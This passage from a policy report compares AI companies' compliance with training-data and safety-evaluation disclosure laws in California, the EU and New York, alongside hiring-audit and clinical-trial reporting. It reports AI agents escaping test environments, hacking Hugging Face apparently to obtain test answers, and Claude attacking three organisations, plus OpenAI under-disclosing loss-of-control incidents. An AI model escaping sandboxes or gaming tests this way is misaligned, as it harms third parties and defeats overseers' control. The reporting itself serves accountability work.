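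xAI also argued that the law violates its right to free speech by forcing it to publish information. Courts usually apply strict scrutiny to laws that compel particular speech, which means that the state must have a compelling reason and a rule closely tailored to it. xAI contended that the law would fail even an easier test, because consumers care how well a model performs, not what it was trained on. Finally, it called the law unconstitutionally vague, since nobody could tell how much detail a "high-level summary" needs.

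California replied that the disclosures are commercial speech (factual information that helps people choose a product), which gets less protection. It also argued that the law requires only general descriptions and that xAI hadn't identified a specific secret it would have to reveal.

Judge Jesus Bernal refused the injunction on 4 March 2026. According to PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law* (2026), he reasoned that datasets could be trade secrets in principle, but that xAI had described the industry in general terms without alleging that its own datasets or cleaning methods were distinctive. xAI had also acknowledged that many AI companies' datasets overlap.

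On free speech, Bernal agreed with California that the law probably regulates commercial speech. The state therefore had to show that the law directly advances a substantial interest and goes no further than necessary. The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026) reproduces much of this part of the order. Bernal thought xAI had "a distinct possibility" of winning on this point, but an injunction requires a likelihood of success. He rejected the vagueness argument for now because the law follows the words "high-level summary" with a "precise list of information".

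xAI appealed, and the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, heard the case on 18 November. One of the judges asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information would end. The court had not ruled by 28 November, according to Popular AI. The original case is on hold, but companies still have to comply with the law.

### How much California can demand

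California's defence of the law could make it harder to enforce. The state is telling the courts that general descriptions are enough, so suing OpenAI for being too general would be awkward. Sokhansanj points out that xAI's trade-secret claim would be much weaker if the attorney general accepted OpenAI's and Anthropic's disclosures, because those disclosures would show that a company can comply without revealing secrets. The attorney general therefore has a reason not to challenge disclosures that give little detail while the appeal is pending.

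But the state can't make the law too lenient either, because it justifies the law as a help to consumers. Bernal gave the example of someone who, before relying on a model, wants to know whether it was trained on certain medical data. OpenAI's page would not answer that question. Bernal left open the possibility that further evidence could show that high-level summaries are of little use to consumers, which would weaken the state's case. California therefore has to defend a level of detail that is useful to consumers but not to competitors, and the law doesn't specify one.

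A law that requires only general answers can still be enforced in part. A company that doesn't say when it first used a dataset has omitted a required item, however general its other answers are. An official could find such gaps in a few minutes, and filling them would rarely expose anything valuable. The requirement to disclose data sources is harder to enforce, because "publicly available data" is an answer, though a very general one. An illustrator could read a complete disclosure of this kind and learn almost nothing about whether the company trained on her drawings.

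Whitmer and Rashkovich (2026), in *What Data Was Your AI Trained On?*, warn that if xAI wins, companies could use its free-speech argument against every state law on AI transparency. They are not neutral, since their organisation filed a brief supporting California, but xAI's argument doesn't depend on anything specific to training data.

### Two readings of the early record

The early filings suggest that some companies will disclose even when no regulator is checking. Four developers filed within about two weeks of the deadline, including one that was suing to block the law. But we can't calculate a compliance rate from these filings. The law covers anyone who substantially modifies a public AI system, so many more developers must have had to file, and the ones we know about are mostly prominent companies that journalists and lawyers were already watching.

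The companies may instead have filed because it took so little effort. As of January 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI had all filed in California but not in the EU, where the duty was five months old and the template required much more information. The threat of enforcement may explain some of this difference, since California could sue companies from the first day, whereas the EU couldn't fine them until August. But California's law had no penalty of its own, so a lawsuit wasn't much of a threat, and the ease of writing a page of generalities is probably the better explanation.

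xAI's later EU filings suggest that a more precise form does get more out of a company. In January it told the California court that the size of its datasets was a trade secret. In July, in xAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for Grok 4.5* (2026), it ticked the box for more than 10 trillion tokens of text. The band is too wide to help a rival much, so xAI could consistently still call the exact figure a secret. But the form gave it a question that it couldn't answer with an adjective.

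Vague wording therefore partly explains why companies disclosed so little in California, much as unclear journal policies let ecologists share little and believe they had complied. It doesn't explain why companies answered "may" to plain yes-or-no questions, or why Anthropic left out dates that the law explicitly calls for. In the EU, companies also left out the main domains they had crawled, which the template clearly calls for. Better wording would make such omissions easier to identify, but companies that fear copyright lawsuits would still have a reason to withhold information.

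## How AI companies have complied with rules on disclosing evaluations

California's SB 53 also requires the largest AI developers to disclose how they assess their models for dangerous abilities. The law took effect on 1 January 2026, the same day that training-data statements were due. A watchdog group has since accused OpenAI of breaking it several times, which OpenAI denies. Compliance across the industry is much harder to judge, because each company writes the standard it has to meet and some of the most informative reports go only to regulators.

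### What SB 53 requires

The law covers "frontier models", which AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) defines as general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Most duties fall on large developers, those with revenue above $500 million in the previous year.

SB 53 covers only catastrophic risk, meaning a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. For example, a model might give expert help with a biological weapon, carry out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or escape its developer's control.

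A large developer must publish a framework that describes how it manages these risks. The framework must cover ten topics, including how the developer decides that a model has become dangerous, how it uses outside assessors, and how it protects unreleased models from theft. The law sets no tests or danger thresholds, but the developer must follow its own framework. It may change the framework but must publish any material change within 30 days and explain the reason.

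The developer must also publish a transparency report by the time it releases a new frontier model or a substantially modified one. The report must summarise the risk assessments the developer made under its framework, give their results, and state how far outside evaluators were involved. The developer can put this in a system card or model card, which many companies already publish with a new model. It may redact trade secrets and anything that would endanger security, but it must explain what kind of information it removed and why, and keep the unredacted version for five years.

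Developers must not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and large developers must not mislead people about whether they follow their frameworks. Statements made in good faith that were reasonable at the time are exempt. Only the attorney general can sue for penalties, which depend on the severity of the breach and can reach $1 million per violation. The maximum is 0.2% of annual revenue for a company that just qualifies as large, and a far smaller share for the biggest developers.

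*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on implementing California's SB 53, describes the law's approach as trusting companies to design and disclose their own safety practices while the government verifies their claims. The verification part is less developed. SB 53 requires the state's Office of Emergency Services to review reports of serious incidents, but it doesn't assign anyone to read the companies' frameworks or transparency reports. Ziosi and colleagues conclude that California needs to strengthen its capacity for evaluation and assessment. Some contributors and advisers to the report have since joined the Office of Emergency Services, Anthropic or OpenAI.

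### The EU's confidential reports and New York's law

Article 55 of the EU's AI Act covers general-purpose models with "systemic risk", broadly the most capable ones. Providers must evaluate these models, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. The EU's Code of Practice sets out one way to comply. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI have signed its safety chapter. Meta hasn't, so it has to show by other means that it complies with the Act.

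Under the code, a provider sends the AI Office a model report before it puts a model on the EU market. The report describes the model's design and abilities, the risks the provider assessed, and the safeguards it added. The provider must also justify its decision that the remaining risk is acceptable, which SB 53 doesn't explicitly require. Outside evaluators should normally help assess the model, unless it is at least as safe as a similar one already assessed. But the provider has to publish a summary of the report only if, and to the extent that, this is necessary to assess or reduce the risks.

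New York's RAISE Act has no compliance record because it doesn't take effect until 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 and approved amendments in March 2026 that brought it closer to California's law, according to Captain Compliance, a company that sells compliance services. The amended act still requires a more detailed framework than California's does and gives companies less time to report incidents.

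| | California SB 53 | EU Article 55 and Code of Practice | New York RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing power that usually brings a model under the rules | More than 10²⁶ operations | More than 10²⁵ operations | More than 10²⁶ operations |
| Who sees the framework | The public | The AI Office, and the public sees a summary if necessary | The public |
| Who sees the report on each model | The public | The AI Office, and the public sees a summary if necessary | The public |
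| Usual deadline for reporting a serious incident | 15 days | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | 72 hours |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Similar to California's |
| When the duties begin | 1 January 2026 | 2 August 2025, with enforcement from 2 August 2026 | 1 January 2027 |

Illinois enacted a similar law in mid-2026. It also requires large developers to have an independent audit of their compliance every year, starting in 2028 (KPMG, 2026).

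### What companies have published

Leading developers were publishing safety frameworks and model cards before any law required them. California's legislators acknowledged this in SB 53 but found the reporting too inconsistent to protect the public. In July 2025 the Carnegie Endowment (2025) similarly criticized developers for varying in when they published model cards, what they included, and whether they published them at all. Google, for instance, released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published its model card about three weeks later. xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025 and published a model card in August. No major developer was publishing risk assessments for models it used only internally.

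The Foundation Model Transparency Index, a scorecard compiled by researchers at Stanford and other universities, gives a rough baseline from just before SB 53 took effect. In December 2025, the 13 companies it assessed averaged 40 points out of 100, down from 58 in 2024. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14 each. Changes in the questions and in the companies assessed may explain some of the fall. The index also covers much besides testing, including training data, computing power and how people use a model, so a company could score poorly overall and still publish a thorough safety evaluation.

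Since SB 53 took effect, OpenAI has published a system card for each of the models in dispute, so its record looks good if we ask only whether it filed something. It published its Frontier Governance Framework in May 2026, more than four months after the law began to require a framework, but its older Preparedness Framework may have met the requirement in the meantime. The disputes are about whether OpenAI kept the promises in these two frameworks and reported the results.

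### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

In early February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said it was the first model to reach the "high" level for cybersecurity under the company's Preparedness Framework. This meant OpenAI was treating the model as capable enough to help cause significant harm through hacking, especially if someone automated the attacks or ran them at scale.

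The Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies, claimed that this rating should have triggered extra safeguards (Nolan, 2026). OpenAI's framework called for protections to keep models that posed a high cybersecurity risk from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding their abilities. According to the Midas Project, OpenAI didn't appear to have put these protections in place before the release. Breaking a promise of this kind is illegal under SB 53, California's new AI safety law, but OpenAI disputes that it violated the law (Nolan, 2026).

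OpenAI replied that the group had misinterpreted the framework, but conceded that the wording was "ambiguous". OpenAI read the framework as requiring the safeguards only for a model that combined high cybersecurity risk with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for extended periods. It had explained this in the safety report it released with GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI said its tests had found no such autonomy in the model and that internal experts, including its Safety Advisory Group, had confirmed the result.

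Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, read the documents and didn't think they were ambiguous. The Midas Project argued that even if they were, OpenAI should have clarified them before releasing the model. Clarifying a framework is also legally different from changing it. If the original wording required the safeguards, dropping them for models without long-range autonomy looks like a material change, and OpenAI would have had to publish a revised framework and justify the change. If OpenAI always meant what it now says, the safety report only explained an existing rule.

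Even on OpenAI's reading, the model had to lack long-range autonomy. OpenAI acknowledged that it had no definitive way to measure this and relied on proxy tests. The Midas Project pointed out that an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model had led global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. This is a reason to want more than the company's own judgement, though it doesn't prove that GPT-5.3-Codex had the kind of autonomy OpenAI meant.

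The ambiguity is only a partial defence. SB 53's exemption for reasonable statements made in good faith applies to the ban on misleading statements, not to the duty to follow a framework. OpenAI could therefore owe a penalty even if it sincerely misread its own framework. But a court would have to decide what the framework required, and SB 53 doesn't specify whether to interpret an unclear framework strictly or in the developer's favour. The public evidence shows that OpenAI wrote an important safeguard unclearly, but it is weaker evidence that OpenAI broke the law.

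### The missing risk tiers

The Midas Project's next complaint is simpler because it depends less on how to interpret a phrase. In September 2026 the group alleged that OpenAI had broken SB 53 at least three times that year, as Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*, reported. In the Frontier Governance Framework, OpenAI had said that it would give each new model a risk tier from one to three in each of four categories:

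- cyber offence
- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons
- harmful manipulation
- loss of control

OpenAI then released a preview of GPT-5.6 in June, GPT-5.6 itself in July and GPT-6 Astra in September. None of the system cards gave a tier in any category.

OpenAI had assessed these models under the Preparedness Framework instead, and rated Astra "critical" for cybersecurity, the highest level. It told Forlini that the older framework remained the foundation of its approach and that the newer one explained how its practices met particular regulations. It again said it was confident in its compliance.

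This is a reasonable answer for cybersecurity, where readers can at least see that OpenAI tested the model and judged it dangerous. It doesn't work for loss of control, because according to the Midas Project the Preparedness Framework has no assessment for that risk. SB 53 also specifically covers loss of control. If OpenAI assigned a tier for it privately, the system card should have summarised the assessment and its result. If OpenAI didn't assign one, it seems not to have followed its framework. It could still argue that tests described elsewhere in its system cards amounted to the same assessment, but readers would have trouble matching those tests to the tiers.

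The four categories match those in the EU's Code of Practice, so OpenAI probably wrote the new framework with both laws in mind. OpenAI may have given the tiers to the AI Office in its confidential model reports. That might satisfy the EU, but it wouldn't meet California's requirement to publish a summary.

### Why evaluation reports are hard to score

Researchers could grade the EU's training-data summaries because every company had to fill in the same template. SB 53 has no such template for evaluation reports, so each company chooses which tests to run and which results would count as concerning.

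Suppose a company reports that its model solved 30 out of 100 hacking exercises, and that its threshold for concern is 50. A reader would need to know how hard the exercises were, whether the model had the tools a real attacker would use, how many attempts it got, and why the company chose 50. With ten attempts at each exercise instead of one, the same model might have passed the threshold. The company could leave out much of this and still plausibly argue that it had published a summary of its assessment and the results.

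Redactions also make compliance harder to check. A company has good reason to remove a passage that would help someone build a weapon, but a redaction could also hide an embarrassing result. Readers can't see the original, so the published justification helps only if they trust it.

Without a common standard, the Midas Project held each company to its own framework. But this makes companies that make specific promises look worse. OpenAI promised tiers in four named categories, so anyone can see that they are missing. A company that promised only to "consider relevant risks before release" would be almost impossible to catch breaking its promise. Because the number of alleged violations depends partly on how specific each framework is and on which companies the watchdogs choose to examine, the accusations against OpenAI don't establish that its rivals complied better.

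The number of reports due is also hard to know. Companies often keep secret how much computing power they used, so outsiders may not know whether a model passed 10²⁶ operations. A modified version of an existing model needs a new report only if the modification is substantial, and each developer describes in its own framework how it decides what counts as substantial. SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology to review some of the law's definitions by 1 January 2027 and to consider whether outsiders can verify which models and companies it covers.

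The public has no reliable way to tell whether Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have each sent the EU's AI Office a thorough model report on every model or missed several. California also keeps some information confidential. Large developers normally send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary every three months of any assessments of catastrophic risk from their internal use of models. The state's public records law exempts these summaries, as well as incident reports. From 2027 the office must publish an annual report on the incidents it has reviewed, but the report will contain only anonymised and combined information, so it won't identify a company that failed to report an incident.

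Companies may be more candid in confidential disclosures, because they can tell a regulator things they wouldn't publish. But the regulator then has to find the omissions without help from the researchers and watchdogs who found the gaps in public documents.

### What California's attorney general has done

When Nolan asked about GPT-5.3-Codex in February, the attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. That month, Bonta said he was building his staff's expertise through an "AI oversight, accountability and regulation program" (The Star, *California builds AI oversight unit and presses on xAI investigation*, 2026). He has not publicly announced a case over the model.

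Bonta sued OpenAI in November, but over a cyberattack. In July, AI agents running on experimental OpenAI models had escaped a test environment and attacked the AI platform Hugging Face. About 700 agents took part over two and a half days, according to the complaint as described in Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). Hugging Face's investigation suggested that the agents were looking for the answers to a cybersecurity test. The attack exposed five customer datasets.

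SB 53 didn't require OpenAI to report the attack, which the state said fell below the law's threshold (Pho, 2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*). Developers have to report a loss of control only if it causes death or injury. They must also report any harm that results from a catastrophic risk, and some cases in which a model deceives its developer to get around safety controls in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote both SB 53 and an earlier, broader bill, thinks Governor Gavin Newsom was wrong to veto the earlier bill and sign SB 53.

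California Attorney General Bonta announced an investigation in September and served OpenAI with a subpoena at the end of the month. His office said in *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026) that it was also monitoring the AI industry's compliance with California laws. He sued on 16 November.

The title page of the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's laws on unfair competition and public nuisance, not SB 53, possibly because these laws don't require the state to connect the attack to a catastrophe on SB 53's scale. The penalties for unfair competition are much smaller than SB 53's, at $2,500 per violation for each defendant, but the Attorney General is also seeking court orders and any profits from the alleged violations.

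Some of the alleged conduct nevertheless resembles what SB 53 forbids. Bonta accuses OpenAI of misleading the public about its safeguards and failing to follow its own internal policies. The unfair competition law covers unlawful business practices, so a breach of SB 53 might help his case.

According to the complaint, OpenAI admitted to the attorney general's office during the investigation that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times in testing. Xinhua reported that OpenAI had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents. If both numbers count the same kind of event, OpenAI had disclosed roughly a third of them. SB 53 probably didn't require it to report most of these incidents, so the gap doesn't show how often it broke the law. But nobody could have found the gap by reading OpenAI's system cards, and even the attorney general doesn't have a full account. He alleges that OpenAI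 refused to give details of all the incidents and answered his subpoenas mainly with public information, blog posts and a few dozen redacted messages.

### The reported EU investigations

The European Commission is reportedly preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic as well. It is doing so because AI agents escaped the companies' test environments and hacked other organisations, not because either company failed to publish or file a disclosure. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, and Anthropic said that its Claude model reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations.

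*EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) relayed a Bloomberg report whose unnamed sources expected EU investigations of the two companies to open in December or January. The European Commission confirmed only that it had sent both companies requests for information and was assessing their replies.

It is also unclear whether the AI Act covers these incidents, because the Act exempts research and the agents escaped during tests. Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that lawyers were already contesting the Act's reach in October. Bloomberg's sources thought the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. To pursue that argument, the Commission would probably have to check the accuracy of the companies' risk assessments by comparing them with what the agents later did, which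 nobody can do from a system card alone.

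## Whether companies respond to disclosure rules as authors do

Companies may have more to gain than authors from incomplete disclosure. An AI company that leaves a data source out of its summary may avoid a lawsuit, while an ecologist who archives a messy spreadsheet saves only a few hours. But companies also have lawyers who track deadlines and watchdogs who notice missing documents, which should make them more likely to comply. Companies have a mixed record under two older disclosure laws. New York City employers have published very little about their hiring algorithms, but drug companies report trial results more reliably than universities do.

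### How AI companies differ from authors

A journal can withhold publication until authors comply. *Proceedings B* got a link or file with 96.5% of its papers partly because editors sent back those without data. No regulator has to approve a training-data summary before a model's release, so a company can launch without one, win customers and see whether anyone complains. This should make companies less likely to file on time than authors at a strict journal. The European Commission can restrict a model's access to the market, but restricting a model that businesses already depend on is a much bigger step than delaying a paper, and companies may doubt that it will happen.

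Regulators have far fewer filers to watch than journals do. A large journal handles thousands of authors, most of whom it rarely sees again, whereas the AI Accountability Lab's list for the EU has 32 providers. An official could look for all of their summaries in a few days, which should make providers more likely to file. This advantage is weaker in California, where the training-data law also covers any small developer that substantially modifies a public system. Rich companies can also challenge a rule in court, as xAI did in California, whereas an ecologist who dislikes a journal's rule can only send the paper elsewhere.

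The two groups also face different risks from disclosure. Authors worried that rivals would scoop them, though few asked for embargoes. Developers worry about copyright suits and about rivals copying their choice of data. These worries discourage disclosure only of certain items. A company loses almost nothing by reporting the size of its data as a range, but it could lose a great deal by naming a website whose owner then sues. For evaluations, the risky items are results that would alarm customers or show that the company broke its own safety framework.

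Legal departments should make companies better at filing, because they know which laws apply and when each document is due. They also know how to disclose as little as the law allows, so a reminder that would help an ecologist with no legal training may do little to change what a company discloses.

Company filings also get more readers. Hardly anyone seems to search archived ecology data for mistakes, but researchers grade the EU summaries, and the Midas Project compares OpenAI's system cards with its promises. Rivals read the filings too, and a company that has filed a full summary has reason to complain about one that hasn't. This attention makes it more likely that someone will notice a gap, but it also makes disclosure riskier, because the readers include lawyers looking for companies to sue.

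On balance, we should expect companies to be better than ecologists at filing something and worse at disclosing whatever others could use against them.

### When disclosure pays

A company that cares only about money will disclose if the expected penalty for withholding is larger than what it gains by withholding. In symbols, disclosure pays when

p × F > G

where p is the chance that the company is caught and pays, F is the penalty, and G is the gain from withholding.

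The condition fits the journals' record fairly well. If an author uploads nothing to a strict journal, p is close to 1 and F is the loss of the paper. If an author leaves the columns unlabelled, p is close to zero at most journals, so skipping the labels is worthwhile even when it saves little time.

Suppose an AI company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million (3% of turnover) for withholding information from its EU summary. If the chance of paying the maximum is 5%, the expected cost of withholding is €30 million (0.05 × €600 million). The 5% is a guess, and a first fine might well be smaller.

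The best-known figure on the other side of the comparison is the $1.5 billion that Anthropic will pay to settle *Bartz v. Anthropic*, in which authors sued it over books it downloaded from the pirate libraries LibGen and PiLiMi. The US District Court for the Northern District of California set out the terms on 20 July in its *Order Granting Final Approval of Class Action Settlement* (2026). The payment comes to about $3,000 for each of 482,460 works before fees and costs.

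The settlement is about 50 times the expected fine, if we treat a euro and a dollar as equal. That ratio exaggerates the case for secrecy, because a company might avoid a payout after disclosing a source or face one after hiding it. The expected cost of disclosure is the payout multiplied by how much disclosure increases its likelihood. The table shows how likely the maximum fine would have to be for disclosure to cost less than secrecy.

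| How much disclosure raises the chance of a $1.5 billion payout | Expected cost of disclosing | Chance of the maximum fine at which the company breaks even |
|---|---|---|
| 1 percentage point | $15 million | 2.5% |
| 2 percentage points | $30 million | 5% |
| 10 percentage points | $150 million | 25% |
| 40 percentage points | $600 million | 100% |

With a 5% chance of a €600 million fine, the company would withhold a source if naming it raised the chance of a payout of this size by even three percentage points. If naming it raised that chance by more than 40 points, the company would withhold it even if the fine were certain.

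The next payout could be much larger or smaller than Anthropic's. The court's notice to authors stated that damages could range from $200 to $150,000 per work, and at the top rate the same books would have cost about $72 billion. Nobody expected a sum that large, but the possibility helps explain why a company might pay a lot to avoid a trial. However, the case concerned pirated books. An earlier ruling had allowed AI companies to train on books they had bought legally, according to JURIST's *Judge approves record $1.5 billion AI copyright settlement involving Anthropic* (2026), so a company that bought its books would risk much less by admitting that it trained on them. The settlement also sets no precedent for other companies, as The Next Web's *Judge signs off on Anthropic’s $1.5bn book piracy settlement* pointed out, and Writer Beware's *Anthropic Settlement Update* (2026) reported that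 several people had appealed against it.

Secrecy didn't protect Anthropic either. The authors sued in 2024, before any training-data summary was due. The two sides settled after extensive discovery, in which each side must hand over evidence, and the court noted that both knew the facts well by then. A company that stores pirated books may be found out whatever it publishes. But someone has to suspect it first, and a frank summary would give every author a reason to do so.

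The condition applies to each item separately because the gain from withholding differs by item. An expected fine of €30 million is more than enough to make a company disclose when its crawlers started, but may be far too little to make it name a legally doubtful source. The condition predicts summaries that exist but have gaps where the information is sensitive, much like the ones companies have published. It predicts less disclosure under California's safety law, SB 53, whose maximum penalty is $1 million per violation. A company that gained $2 million from a violation would still profit even if it were certain to be caught, so companies that publish thorough evaluation reports under that law must have other reasons.

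The formula leaves out several of these reasons. Customers, investors and employees may think less of a company that hides information, and many people obey the law simply because it is the law. Losing market access could also cost more than a fine. If our imaginary company earns a quarter of its turnover in the EU, about €420 million a month, a 5% chance of a one-month suspension would add about €21 million in lost sales to the expected cost of withholding.

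The AI Office normally asks for information before it fines anyone, which also weakens deterrence. A company can stay silent until it gets a request and then comply, so its chance of being caught may be high while its chance of being fined stays low. Some companies also fail to disclose because they forget to write a summary for an old model, not because they have weighed fines against lawsuits.

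### New York City's law on hiring algorithms

Local Law 144 is a useful test because it requires companies to publish potentially embarrassing evaluations of AI systems. Since July 2023, New York City has required employers that use certain automated tools in hiring or promotion to have an independent auditor test the tools for race and sex bias every year. Employers must post a summary of the results on their websites and tell applicants that they use the tools.

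The audit compares how often different groups pass a screening tool. If 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women pass, the women's impact ratio is 40% ÷ 50%, or 0.8. US regulators generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of possible discrimination. The city's law sets no minimum and requires only that the employer publish the ratio.

For *Null Compliance*, Wright and colleagues (2024) had 155 students search the websites of 391 employers for these documents in autumn 2023. The students searched as job seekers would, spending up to half an hour on each employer. The team found audit reports from 18 employers (5%) and notices to applicants from 13 (3%). Counting only the 267 employers with open jobs in the city makes little difference, with 14 reports and 12 notices. The sample was largely employers that hire Cornell graduates, so other employers may behave differently.

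Wright and colleagues warn against concluding that 95% of employers broke the law. The law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Two companies can use the same software and have different duties, depending on how each describes its own hiring process. Of 26 employers that answered the team's emails, 23 said the law didn't apply to them. One said it had chosen not to use its tools for New York jobs, which is a legal way to avoid publishing an audit. The researchers called the situation "null compliance" because an outsider who finds no report can't tell whether the employer owed one.

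Employers had strong incentives not to disclose. Fines go up to $1,500 per violation per day, or $547,500 a year for one continuing violation, and a discrimination case can cost much more. An employer that published an audit showing a ratio of 0.6 would be giving plaintiffs evidence for such a case. Under the deterrence condition, that employer should withhold the audit even if it expects to be caught.

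The audits that employers did publish look suspiciously good. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) reports that 96% of the 386 impact ratios in Wright's collection were above 0.8. Most tools may in fact score above 0.8, or employers with bad results may have decided that the law did not cover their tools. The paper also reports that many applicants' race or sex was missing from the data, and that including these applicants could bring some ratios below 0.8.

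Their own search lasted until November 2024 and took hundreds of hours, partly because the city keeps no central collection of audits. It turned up 116 audits in 44 reports. About 2% of the Fortune 500, the largest US companies, had an audit, though more than 98% use software to track applicants. Much of that software may not meet the law's definition. Some employers had posted each new audit at the same web address as the last one, so the old results disappeared.

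Employers had little reason to fear the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces the law. New York State's Comptroller, who audits public agencies, examined the department's work up to June 2025 and called its enforcement ineffective. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the department had reviewed the bias audits of 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems at the same companies. In addition, 75% of the staff's test calls to the city's complaint line never reached the department. Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* reports that one caller was advised to complain to the employer.

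The department had picked the 32 companies it reviewed from lists of employers that had already published audits, so it could catch an employer that published a poor audit but not one that published nothing. Publishing nothing was therefore safer. The department told the Comptroller that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance. It agreed to adopt 10 of the 13 recommendations in full, but refused to set up a process for finding violations that nobody had complained about. Wright and colleagues had thought the law gave the department no power to look for such violations, but the Comptroller concluded that it had this power and rarely used it.

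Enforcement may now become stricter. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) describes a department with more money, more staff and a new research division led by a former federal consumer-protection official, and advises companies to list their automated hiring tools. Cunningham and Witt's *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (2026) likewise warns employers not to assume that limited enforcement so far means they are safe. All of these authors work for firms that sell legal advice or, in Timko and Schmidt's case, bias audits, so they have an interest in employers taking the threat seriously. Repeating the students' search would be a better way to tell whether employers have done so.

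### Clinical trials

US law also requires sponsors, the organisations that run clinical trials, to post the results of certain trials on the public registry ClinicalTrials.gov within a year of collecting the main data. Sponsors include companies and universities, so we can compare how the two respond to the same rule. The law dates from 2007, but it was unclear which trials it covered until a new regulation took effect in 2017.

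DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre (2020), in *Compliance With Legal Requirement To Report Clinical Trial Results On ClinicalTrials.gov*, checked all 4,209 trials that were due to report by September 2019. Sponsors had submitted results on time for 1,722 of them (40.9%) and at some point for 2,686 (63.8%). The share submitted on time had stopped rising in mid-2018.

Companies reported on time more often than universities, hospitals and similar sponsors. After adjusting for differences between the trials, their odds of doing so were 3.08 times as high. If universities reported 30% of their trials on time, for example, companies would report about 57% of similar trials on time. The odds that companies reported at any time were only 1.62 times as high. Federal agencies had the lowest on-time rate, at 31.4% of trials.

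The sponsor's experience mattered even more. The odds of reporting on time were about 12 times as high for the sponsors with the most registered trials as for those with the fewest. Large sponsors probably have staff whose job is to report results. A 2018 survey of academic centres, which *Evaluating the current landscape of clinical trials registration and results reporting policies* (2025) revisits, found that only 35% had a written policy on reporting results. Like the ecologists, many academic researchers may have failed to comply because they were disorganised.

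However, once a trial was overdue, companies were less likely than other sponsors to report it. We would expect this if companies have good systems for meeting deadlines and withhold some results on purpose, though some of these trials may have been abandoned.

DeVito and colleagues blamed the poor overall record on the lack of enforcement. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) could have fined sponsors more than $10,000 a day but apparently hadn't. Weak enforcement can't explain why companies did better than universities, because it applied to both. Companies may care more about staying on good terms with the FDA because they need its approval to sell their products, which gives the agency some of the leverage that a journal has over an author.

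The latest official figure is slightly better. *FDA Reminds More Than 2,200 Sponsors and Researchers to Disclose Trial Results* (FDA, 2026) reports that 29.6% of probably covered trials had no results, so sponsors had submitted something for about 70%. The change from 63.8% isn't reliable evidence of a trend, because the FDA used its own method and, as King & Spalding's *FDA Reminds Sponsors and Researchers to Disclose Clinical Trial Results to ClinicalTrials.gov* points out, didn't disclose the period it examined. The agency's commissioner at the time accused companies of "suppressing unfavorable clinical trial results", but the announcement doesn't give separate figures for companies and universities.

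Among smaller recent studies, *Trends in clinical research in Saudi Arabia* (2026) covers completed trials there, and *Methodology of clinical trials on sodium-glucose cotransporter 2 inhibitors registered on ClinicalTrials.gov* (2024) covers one class of diabetes drugs. *Availability of consent forms in ClinicalTrials.gov for industry-sponsored trials* (2025) concerns a different document, the form volunteers sign before joining a trial.

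| What sponsors posted | Company trials | Comparison group |
|---|---|---|
| Results, trials in Saudi Arabia | 48% | 4% of trials run by others |
| Results, trials of one class of diabetes drugs | 46.1%, including trials partly funded by companies | 11.2% of trials without company funding |
| Consent forms, trials begun since January 2019 | 0.6% | 21% of federally funded trials |

The first two rows include many trials that US law doesn't cover, so the low percentages aren't failure rates. They do suggest that the gap between companies and universities persists. The gap reverses in the last row because the duty to post consent forms applies to federally funded trials and not to purely commercial ones. Companies post results in large numbers but almost never post consent forms when the law doesn't require it.

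The diabetes study also gives a rough idea of the legal duty's effect. Sponsors had posted results for 110 of the 124 trials that the law covered, but for only about a quarter of the other 687. The covered trials were probably larger and more important, which would explain part of the difference. Results also tend to come late. *Assessing compliance to reporting mandates in glioblastoma-related clinical trials* (2025) found that 13% of covered trials for this type of brain cancer met the one-year deadline, but 82.7% had reported within five years.

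Withholding a trial result can increase a drug company's risk in lawsuits, whereas an AI company facing copyright claims may be safer if it says nothing. The fine for a missing result is now up to $15,107 a day, or about $5.5 million a year, which is little compared with the sales of a successful drug. But Greenberg Traurig's *FDA Sends Notices to More Than 2200 Sponsors* warns that people suing a drug company could use an FDA notice about missing results against it. After the FDA sent its reminders, Foley & Lardner's *Clinical Trial Transparency Enforcement* (2026) advised sponsors to check all their overdue trials immediately.

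### Which record fits which AI rule

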